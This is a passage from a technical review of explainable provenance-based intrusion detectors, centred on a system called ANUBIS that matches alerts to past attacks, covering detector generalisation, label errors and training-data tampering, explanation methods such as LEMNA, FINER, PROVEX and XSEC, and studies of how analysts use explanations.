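Three teams re-examined provenance-based detectors in 2026. None tested ANUBIS, and most of the detectors they studied learn from normal activity instead of labelled attacks. Their results still matter for matching alerts to training examples, because a network that can't separate attacks from harmless activity on a new computer is unlikely to produce meaningful distances there.

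Xiao and colleagues ran five detectors on data from the two security services. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for the five detectors:

| Training data | Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The same Windows test machine | Staged attack | 0.87 |
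| A customer's Windows computer | The same staged attack | 0.60 |
| A Linux test machine | The same staged attack | 0.49 |
| The same cloud server on earlier days | Real cryptocurrency mining | 0.61 |
| The same computer on earlier days | Real theft of information | 0.57 |

The paper reports losses of 27% and 38% from changing computers and operating systems, but these are percentage points, and the 38-point loss applies only to the change from Linux to Windows. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on Windows and tested them on Linux, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.64. They suggest that the Windows machine provided more varied training data.

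On the two real attacks, four of the five detectors had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.64, while NodLink had 0.92 and 0.94. Xiao and colleagues attribute NodLink's success on the mining attack to the attackers' encoded command lines, which were very unusual on that server. For ANUBIS, this may mean that a match found on one organisation's computers shouldn't be trusted on another's until someone has tested it there. Anjum and colleagues note that their data come from Windows machines with similar workloads, and that a more varied network might need more training data.

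Xiao and colleagues also ran the detectors for a week on a computer whose activity changed every day. Three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of the harmless items. For two detectors, about half of the false alarms came from activity that was already in the training data but rare, such as a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. In those cases, a system that searched the training data for a harmless precedent could have found one and shown it to the analyst.

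Guerra and colleagues asked how much of a detector's success could come from unfamiliar program names. They compared four neural-network detectors with a simple list that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. These are the F1 scores on four sets of DARPA recordings:

| Data | List of known programs | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 |
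| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The list scored highest on all four. The scores are low partly because the researchers set high alert thresholds to avoid false alarms. With a lower threshold, their own network, Theseus, reached 0.623 on Theia and outscored the list, so a network can learn more than names if the data are detailed enough. On Cadets, FiveDirections and Trace, many processes lack details such as a path or a full command line.

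If a network can do well on a test using program names alone, it may learn little else. ANUBIS receives the name and location of each event's parent process, so it could match two attacks mainly because both involve programs that rarely appear in normal activity. The analyst might then search for a shared technique that the network never detected.

A detector can also miss most of an attack even when its alerts are mostly correct. On Cadets, an average of 88% of the alerts from a detector called Velox were correct, but its F1 was only 0.007 because it found so few of the attack's processes. Even perfect matches for those alerts would explain only a small part of the attack.

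A network changes during training, so researchers have to choose which saved version to report. Moon and colleagues inspected nine released programs and found that the developers of four had used the labels of the test data to choose a version or an alert threshold. They measured the effect of choosing a version this way on two detectors, with two datasets each, using a score that summarises how many attack campaigns a detector finds at each level of precision. When they reported the final version instead, the average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. For Velox on Theia, it fell from 0.755 to 0.423. The better detector on each dataset stayed the same, so the published rankings may be more reliable than the published scores.

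They also found that another detector, MAGIC, had trained on events recorded after the test period. A system that retrieved training examples for MAGIC's alerts could therefore return events that happened after the alerts.

### Wrong labels and tampered training data

A wrong label can corrupt both a prediction and its explanation. If a harmless training script is labeled "attack" and the network flags a similar script, the matched example will appear to support the alert, even though both result from the same mistake. If an attack is labeled harmless, the network may miss similar attacks, and the analyst will then receive neither an alert nor a match.

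Researchers disagree about which items are malicious even in well-known test data. Moon and colleagues compared two published lists of the malicious items in the Cadets data, one with 12,852 items and the other with 46. MAGIC's alerts have a precision of 0.944 when scored against the longer list and less than 0.001 against the shorter one. Moon and colleagues don't decide which list is right. A collection of past attacks built from the longer list would consist almost entirely of items that count as harmless under the shorter one.

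Sometimes an attacker is already present when monitoring begins, so the supposedly normal training data includes the attack. This happened in the information theft that Xiao and colleagues studied. NodLink still detected the attack, because the attacker's activity was rare compared with everything else on the computer. When the researchers replaced the training data with clean logs from a test machine, NodLink's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.55. The clean logs differed so much from this computer's normal activity that NodLink flagged most of the computer's activity. Such an intruder could affect a supervised detector like ANUBIS more, because its developers would have labelled the intruder's traces as harmless.

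Retraining gives attackers another opportunity. Anjum and colleagues warn that when analysts add new traces to the training data, an attacker who knows the system may try to get malicious traces included among the harmless examples. ANUBIS would then classify similar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so the uncertainty score would not reveal the error. Counting neighbours would not reveal it either, because the planted traces would be the neighbours that support the wrong answer.

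Credibility can help find isolated labelling mistakes. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images that the method had labelled with high credibility but differently from the recorded label, and found several digits and house numbers whose recorded labels were wrong or doubtful. A security team could check its training traces the same way, as long as the software didn't count a trace as its own neighbour. This wouldn't reveal a large group of planted traces, because they would be neighbours and support one another's labels.

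To defend against tampering, the team needs evidence from outside the training data. It could record who labelled each trace, when, and on what grounds, and show this beside the matched example. It could also keep a set of carefully checked attacks that it never uses for training, and run the detector on them after every update. If the new version misses an attack that the old one caught, the team can hold back the update and inspect the traces added since the old version was trained.

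## What does a matched example give an analyst, and what does it leave out?

A matched attack suggests to an analyst what may be happening and what to look for next. It doesn't show which events raised the alert, what would have prevented it, or whether harmless activity would fit the alert just as well. Explanations that mark parts of the input provide some of this missing information but leave out other things. Anjum and colleagues report no test of ANUBIS with analysts, and the few existing user studies are encouraging in some ways but also give reasons for caution.

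### Dismissing, investigating and containing

An analyst who opens an alert can dismiss it, investigate it or contain the threat, for example by disconnecting the computer. Suppose the alert is the trace winword.exe → cmd.exe → update.exe, and the matched example is an attack in which Excel started PowerShell, which then downloaded tool.exe.

The match is least useful for deciding whether to dismiss the alert, because ANUBIS matches false alarms to attacks too. But it gives the analyst a specific hypothesis to check. If the Excel attack began with an email attachment, the analyst can find out where report.docx came from. If the company's accounting software created the file a minute earlier, that hypothesis looks much weaker, though the alert could still come from a different attack.

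The match helps more with an investigation. If tool.exe contacted an outside server after ten minutes and then copied passwords, the analyst can look for the same behaviour from update.exe. ANUBIS doesn't display these later steps, but the software could find them by following the training data's provenance graph forward from the matched trace. However, an analyst can't tell from a single match whether a step is common or was one attacker's choice. If four of the five closest attacks, all from separate intrusions, went on to copy passwords, the analyst should check for that immediately.

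For containment, the most useful thing to know about a past attack would be how it was stopped. If disconnecting the computer and resetting one password ended it, the analyst has a plan to start from. But the training examples in ANUBIS are event traces, which don't record how anyone responded. A security team would have to link each trace to the team's records of that incident and check that the same remedy would work against the new attack, since resetting a password won't stop an attacker who has installed a second way in.

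### What would have changed the verdict

The match also doesn't show which similarities affected the network's output. If the traces matched because both contain a command interpreter, the analyst's next step is to read the command, but if they matched because of their timing, the cause could be a slow disk.

It would also help to know what would have made the trace look normal. DeepAID, one of the methods examined in *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), searches for the closest normal version of a suspicious input and shows the difference. In the paper's example, a network had read ten log entries from a storage system and flagged the next one, an error in a process that handles data packets. DeepAID replaced that entry with "Verification succeeded" and left the other ten unchanged. For the Word alert, a similar method might replace cmd.exe with chrome.exe, which would show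 the analyst that the verdict depended on the shell.

The replacement doesn't have to be something that happened on a real computer, whereas the closest harmless training trace is a recorded event that the analyst can look up. However, that trace may differ from the alert in many ways at once.

### LEMNA and the early security explanations

Most explanations in security mark parts of the input instead of showing a matching training example. LIME, which fits a linear formula to the network's responses, was already popular for images and text when *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) argued that it suits security data badly. LIME treats every feature as independent, but a byte of machine code means little without its neighbours. A single linear formula may also be too simple to describe the network's behaviour around a given input.

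LEMNA therefore fits several linear formulas at once and limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ:

```
prediction ≈ π1 × (β1 · x) + ... + πK × (βK · x)

for each formula k:   |βk2 − βk1| + |βk3 − βk2| + ... ≤ S
```

Here x is the input, βk is the list of coefficients in formula k, and πk is that formula's weight. A small S gives neighbouring bytes similar coefficients, so LEMNA tends to select runs of bytes. To explain an input, LEMNA makes 500 altered copies, records the network's prediction for each, fits the formulas, and takes the coefficients of the formula that fits best near the input.

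Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on networks that find where each function begins in a program's machine code. When they blanked out the five of 200 bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, at most 25% of the predictions stayed the same. They also used the explanations to repair a detector of malicious PDF files. For each mistake, they added copies of the file to the training data with the misleading features randomised, and retrained the network. Mistakes on 3,000 test files fell from 41 to 15. However, the added copies appear to come from mistakes on those same test files, so the result doesn't show how much the repair would help with new files.

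Later tests were less favourable. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) ran LEMNA twice on the same inputs and compared the ten features it ranked highest each time. On three datasets, the two lists shared between 38% and 74% of their features. LIME's lists shared only 12% on malicious PDFs, so an analyst who ran it twice on the same file would see about nine of the ten features change.

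Explanation methods can also contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six of them on four security systems. For one piece of source code, LRP marked two variables as evidence of a vulnerability, while LIME marked the same two as evidence against it. The paper recommends LRP and integrated gradients, which both use the network's internal values instead of approximating the network from outside.

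### FINER marks whole functions

Even a faithful explanation can be useless if it marks features that mean little on their own. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used LIME to explain why a network had flagged an Android app with 28,245 instructions. The ten instructions that LIME marked were scattered through the app, and no single instruction is malicious on its own, so an analyst would learn very little from them.

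FINER marks functions, which are the units that malware analysts read:

1. A standard analysis tool divides the program into functions.
2. Several attribution methods each score the functions.
3. For each method, the software replaces the highest-scoring functions with material from harmless programs and measures how far the malware score falls.
4. The software combines the methods' scores and gives more weight to methods that caused a larger fall.

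He and colleagues also retrain the classifier beforehand on altered programs, such as malware with its most suspicious parts removed. This slightly improved the accuracy of all three classifiers they tested.

Experts had labelled the malicious functions in 13 files from three known malware families. FINER ranked the functions more accurately than DeepReflect, an earlier tool, in 11 of the 13 files. In a password-stealing program with 81 functions, the two that carried out most of the malicious activity were at the top of FINER's list.

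The marked functions don't account for most of the network's score, though. Replacing the top 25 lowered the malware score by an average of only 0.18 for the Android classifier and 0.21 for a Windows one. Lowering it by about 0.5 required replacing 1,000 functions for Android and 350 for Windows. The list may point an analyst to the right code even though the network also relied on much else.

### PROVEX marks events in a provenance graph

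*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that reads a provenance graph and predicts each event's type from earlier events. KAIROS treats events that it predicts badly as suspicious. PROVEX learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each nearby event, keeping as few events as possible while leaving the suspicion score almost unchanged.

They tested it on one DARPA attack, in which a web server called nginx started a command shell called bash. To check the weights, they removed one event at a time and ran KAIROS again:

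| Removed event | Fall in suspicion score | Alert afterwards | Weight from PROVEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web server starts the shell | 78% | Gone | 0.85 |
| The shell accesses a file called lib.so | 52% | Gone | 0.79 |
| The shell contacts an outside address | 41% | Gone | 0.72 |
| The remote-login service accesses a log | 3% | Still raised | 0.12 |
| The task scheduler accesses temporary storage | 1% | Still raised | 0.08 |

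The first three falls add up to 171%, so they can't be separate shares of the score. The events probably matter in combination, and removing any one of the three prevents the alert. A matched example doesn't show what would have changed the verdict in this way. Dhanuka and Rastogi list this information among the things PROVEX doesn't provide, although they computed it for this table. They could presumably add it to the analyst's report with little extra work.

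They also write that PROVEX can't show the analyst that a pattern resembles a known tactic. A matched attack could, which is a good reason to show it alongside PROVEX's explanation.

Removing all the marked events together lowered the network's predicted probability by 0.82, and keeping only those events lowered it by 0.15. Both results suggest that PROVEX found the events that mattered. But the paper covers a single attack and doesn't compare the marked events with randomly chosen ones. It also defines sufficiency inconsistently. In the results, a low value is good, but an earlier passage describes a high value as good. The sample output has a sufficiency of 0.81, which an analyst could easily mistake for a good score when it is bad, or the reverse.

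PROVEX explains false alarms as readily as attacks. When KAIROS flagged rare but harmless activity after the attack, PROVEX marked the events that had caused the score, such as a maintenance process doing something unusual. An analyst who knows the machine might recognise the process and dismiss the alert, but one who doesn't might take the marked events as evidence that the process is malicious.

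### XSEC builds the explanation into the classifier

XSEC, the system built by Shreekumar and colleagues, classifies each input by comparing it with "prototypes", which are lists of numbers learned during training. This resembles case-based explanation, but an analyst can't read a prototype as an account of an incident.

Each prototype has a mask that selects a few of the input's features. A network converts the selected features into an activation and measures how far that activation is from the prototype. These distances alone determine the prediction. The explanation lists the features that the closest prototypes' masks select, so it comes from the same comparison as the prediction.

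XSEC's accuracy averaged 97.3% on five security datasets, close to that of ordinary networks. But its false alarm rate on phishing websites was 7.1%, compared with 3.1% for a standard convolutional network. Analysts would get more than twice as many false alarms, and faster, more consistent explanations may not make up for that.

The researchers also show how XSEC explained two flagged network connections, one a real attack and the other harmless:

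| Listed feature | Real attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Packets of 128 to 256 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| Incoming packets | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum time to live | 254 | 254 |
| Return traffic, in bytes per second | Not listed | 0 |
| Longest packet | 100 | 44 |

The explanations are almost identical, so they wouldn't help an analyst tell the attack from the false alarm. One reason may be that the masks are fixed after training. Every connection that matches the same prototypes gets the same list of features, and only the values differ.

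The list is more useful to an engineer. Time to live is a counter that each router reduces by one, and its value depends on the route and on how the sending computer is set up. Most harmless connections in this dataset had a value of 31, while attacks often had higher values. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a peculiarity of the dataset, but count it in XSEC's favour that it ranked the feature so highly. The ranking also suggests that the detector has partly learned how someone configured a test network. Warnecke and colleagues likewise found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions of all four systems they studied. An analyst shown a matched attack instead would probably have missed the detector's reliance on time to live, with little reason to notice that one counter matches between two connections with dozens of features each.

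### One alert, explained in different ways

This is what each kind of explanation might display for the Word alert. All the values are invented, and some of the methods would need adapting to event traces:

| Explanation | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Matched attack | Excel → PowerShell → tool.exe, from a phishing attack |
| LEMNA | Parent process 0.41, event type 0.38, time of day 0.02 |
| FINER | Everything cmd.exe did, marked as one block |
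| PROVEX | Word → cmd.exe 0.85, cmd.exe → update.exe 0.60, Word → Chrome 0.05 |
| XSEC | Parent process, event type and number of files written, each with its value |
| DeepAID | The trace would be normal if Word had started Chrome instead of cmd.exe |

Only the matched attack gives the analyst a name for what may be happening and a record of what followed. The other explanations point to cmd.exe, but the analyst must already know why a shell started by Word is a bad sign. An experienced analyst will know, but a new analyst, or anyone facing a rarer technique, may need the past case to understand the alert.

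### What security experts wanted

Bhusal and colleagues interviewed four security experts and showed each of them explanations from their own field, none of which were matched examples. The first expert, who had more than ten years' experience, looked at seven explanations of the flagged storage log. Several ranked an ordinary "receiving" entry as the most important, which surprised the expert, who thought it shouldn't have been chosen at all. The expert couldn't decide which method to use without knowing each method's confidence level.

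A malware expert with more than ten years' experience compared lists of features that explanation methods had produced for a malicious PDF detector. The expert would keep only the methods that put the average position of the images at the top, so the expert was judging plausibility. If the network had relied on something else, the expert would have rejected the faithful explanations and kept the misleading ones. The expert was also intrigued by one unfamiliar feature and asked for "actual examples where the feature was helpful", along with an explanation in words.

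The other two experts worked on images altered to fool a network. Both criticized the explanations, and one saw little difference between those for normal and altered images. The researchers rated the explanations' usefulness for taking action as low for logs and images, and low to medium for malware.

The malware expert's request is the closest thing in these interviews to support for matched examples. But only one person made it, and that person asked for a case that shows why a marked feature matters. A matched attack with no features marked wouldn't fully meet that request.

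He et al. asked five experienced malware analysts about FINER, and all five expected marked functions to be more useful than marked instructions. The analysts then read malware samples that would take about 26 minutes each to analyse, and chose between explanations from FINER and DeepReflect. They preferred FINER every time and gave it an average of 4 out of 5. For some samples, they thought it could save more than 70% of the work. The researchers didn't time the analysts with and without the explanations, so the saving is an estimate. The analysts also suggested showing how the marked functions were connected, which would make the list of suspicious parts more like an account of the attack.

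### Experiments on explanation by example

Experiments outside security have tested examples as explanations more directly. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a program that predicted people's blood-alcohol levels. They asked people to assess predictions explained by either a similar past case or a rule, and the cases scored significantly better.

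However, the nearest case may not be the most convincing. In *Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argue for a case that lies between the new case and the boundary with the other class. Suppose the program predicts that a man who drank five pints is over the legal limit. A similar man who was over the limit after four pints supports this better than one who was over it after five and a half. For the Word alert, the equivalent would be a confirmed attack with fewer suspicious signs, such as one in which the shell never wrote a program file.

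A convincing example can also make a wrong answer seem more correct. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran three studies in which people judged how a network read handwritten digits, with error rates ranging from 3% to 60%. Some people saw similar training images beside each answer, and they rated the network's wrong answers as more correct than the others did. *Play MNIST for Me!* (2020), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found the same effect in two experiments with 349 participants. It also found that people trusted the network less once its error rate rose above 4%.

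That is worrying for a tool like ANUBIS, because when the network flags a harmless script, the analyst sees it beside a real attack and may find the false alarm more reasonable. Many security teams also see error rates far above 4% among their alerts. But these participants were judging digits, which anyone can read, and nobody knows whether trained analysts would respond the same way.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of explaining an AI system's answers, marking features and showing examples. Participants thought aloud while they made two kinds of prediction with the system's help. Marked features didn't improve their decisions and made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. With examples, they made better decisions than with marked features, and people and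 AI together did better than either alone.

The two results may be compatible, because Kenny and colleagues measured what people thought of answers the network had already given, while Chen and colleagues measured the decisions people made themselves. Examples may help people overrule an AI when some of them contradict its answer. ANUBIS shows one attack for every alert it explains, so its examples never contradict the alert.

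### A test on analysts

No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have compared analysts' decisions on the same alerts with and without matched examples. Dhanuka and Rastogi, for example, relied on informal feedback from peers.

Such a test could compare analysts' decisions on alerts shown alone, with the matched attack, and with both an attack and a harmless case. About half of the alerts should be false alarms, and the researchers would record whether each decision was right and how long it took.

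It would need more than five analysts. A common rule of thumb for the number of decisions in each group is:

```
n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²
```

Here p is the average share of correct decisions and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. To distinguish 70% from 80%, each group needs n = 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 300 decisions. Three groups would need 900, which 45 analysts could provide by judging 20 alerts each. The number actually needed would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar.

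### What a report to an analyst should contain

Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports a report with more in it than one matched attack.

The explanation should show several cases, including harmless ones, since Chen and colleagues' results suggest that examples can help people overrule an AI when it is wrong. The hardware trojan detector already shows engineers five neighbouring training examples with their labels. The cases should come from separate incidents, or the analyst may see five near-identical runs of the same program.

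The report should also give the distance to each case, beside the usual distance for known attacks. The developers could go further and work out what the distances imply. Suppose that 60% of real attacks, but only 15% of false alarms, are closer to a past attack than to any harmless trace. If one alert in ten is real, the chance that an alert of this kind is real is:

```
(0.1 × 0.60) / (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.31
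```

The comparison has roughly tripled the probability that the alert is real, but the alert is still more likely to be false. A report that showed only the matched attack would probably make the alert seem more likely to be real than it is.

The report should mark the parts that correspond, since even Anjum and colleagues needed detailed analysis to see a resemblance in their own example. The malware expert's request and the comments on FINER also support marking the relevant parts of a case and connecting them. The marks should distinguish parts that only look alike from parts that changed the distance when the software altered them. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a security practitioner can't examine a large set of features at once, so the report shouldn't mark too many parts.

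Each matched example should show which computer it came from and where its label came from. A label from a confirmed investigation deserves more weight than one assigned by an automated rule. If every matched attack came from the same test network, the detector may have learned to recognize that network rather than attacks.

For the Word alert, such a report might look like this:

```
ALERT   winword.exe → cmd.exe → update.exe

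An analyst might see three matched examples for an alert. The closest, at a distance of 0.14, is an attack on a finance laptop on 3 March that followed the sequence Excel → PowerShell → tool.exe, then contacted an outside server and copied passwords. An investigation confirmed it. The second, at 0.19, is harmless activity that IT confirmed came from accounting software, which runs Word → cmd.exe → invoice.txt every Friday. The third, at 0.35, is a 2019 attack on a test network, labelled by the attack team, that followed the sequence Word → PowerShell → a.exe.

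HOW CLOSE IS 0.14?   62 of 99 known attacks had a more distant match.
MATTERED MOST        Office program starts a command interpreter.
DIFFERENCE           The harmless case wrote a text file, not a program.
```

The harmless case is nearly as close a match as the nearest attack, so the analyst shouldn't disconnect the computer based on the match alone. But the accounting software has only written text files, and this shell wrote a program. The analyst can start by examining update.exe and checking whether it has contacted an outside server.
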